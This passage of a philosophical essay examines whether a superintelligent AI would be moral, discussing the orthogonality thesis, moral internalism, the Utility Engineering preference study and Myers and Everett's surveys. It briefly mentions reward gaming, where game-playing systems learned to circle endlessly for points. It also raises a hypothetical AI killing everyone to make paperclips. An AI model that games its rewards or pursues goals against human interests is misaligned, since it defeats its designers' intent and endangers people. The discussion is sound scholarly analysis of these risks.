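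His opponents can appeal to moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to imply that it would want to act on them. Many philosophers accept at least part of this argument. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent did so for internalism.

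Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement and does not predict what a machine will do. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that verdict does not prevent the killing. Hare's prescriptivity is a form of internalism, and he faced the same difficulty with the amoralist.

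The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. If so, engineers who tried to remove a machine's moral sensitivity might damage its intelligence too. Dung points out that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an immoral superintelligence could be possible but very unlikely. He also replies that being good at moral thinking is different from being motivated by it. But Railton's suggestion could still be true of motivation, and only evidence about how machines learn could settle that.

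Some evidence favours Dung. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and a system learns to get as much of it as possible. The reward can be almost anything, even something pointless. Game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points that their designers had intended for something else. However, Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks, or whether such broad abilities would limit the goals it could have.

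### What present systems suggest

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they learn from text written by people and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. On this account, they also need those values, because a system without some sense of what matters would have too many options to search.

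This is a good reason to expect language models to have information about what people care about. But people also write manifestos and instructions for torture, and a system needs information about what matters to people in order to hurt them efficiently. Heylighen adds that the models have no goals of their own and get them from users' prompts. This may be somewhat reassuring about the models, but it is less reassuring about their users, who could include fanatics. Tarsney describes how developers can embed a language model in a larger system that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan and carries it out automatically.

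Researchers have also begun to measure whether the models' preferences are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes giving a model choices across many scenarios and checking whether a single utility function fits its stated preferences. The fit improved as models became more capable. This test is more demanding than constructing a utility function from whatever an agent does, because the researchers set the options in advance and no utility function would fit circular preferences among them.

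The result is limited evidence of what the models prefer. It concerns their stated preferences, which may differ from how they act when carrying out a task. More capable models may also answer more consistently only because they understand the questions better. Because the researchers decide which outcomes count as the same, a model, like Sen's polite guest, could look inconsistent when it isn't.

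Even if the models are becoming more coherent, that is no reason to think their values are improving, because a utility function can represent cruel preferences as well as kind ones. *Utility Engineering* studies which values a model has as a separate question, and suggests that correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it as it becomes more autonomous.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite research finding that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and report that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation comes from developers' choices and doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

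In nine studies with about 3,900 participants, published in 2026, Myers and Everett found that people who read about a more intelligent machine expected it to be more moral. In one study, 362 participants in Britain read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rose suddenly from very low to superhuman. The text defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Participants still thought the rise would make both Tom and OmegaAI care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The effect was about twice as large for the machine as for Tom (a standardized effect of 1.07 against 0.56).

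Some participants may have thought of fairness partly as a skill, since the question about it mentioned being unbiased. But the pattern appeared across several designs, and it should make us suspicious of the feeling that a sufficiently intelligent machine would obviously see that it ought to be kind. In another study, Myers and Everett asked people directly how an agent would change if it became far more intelligent. Participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.
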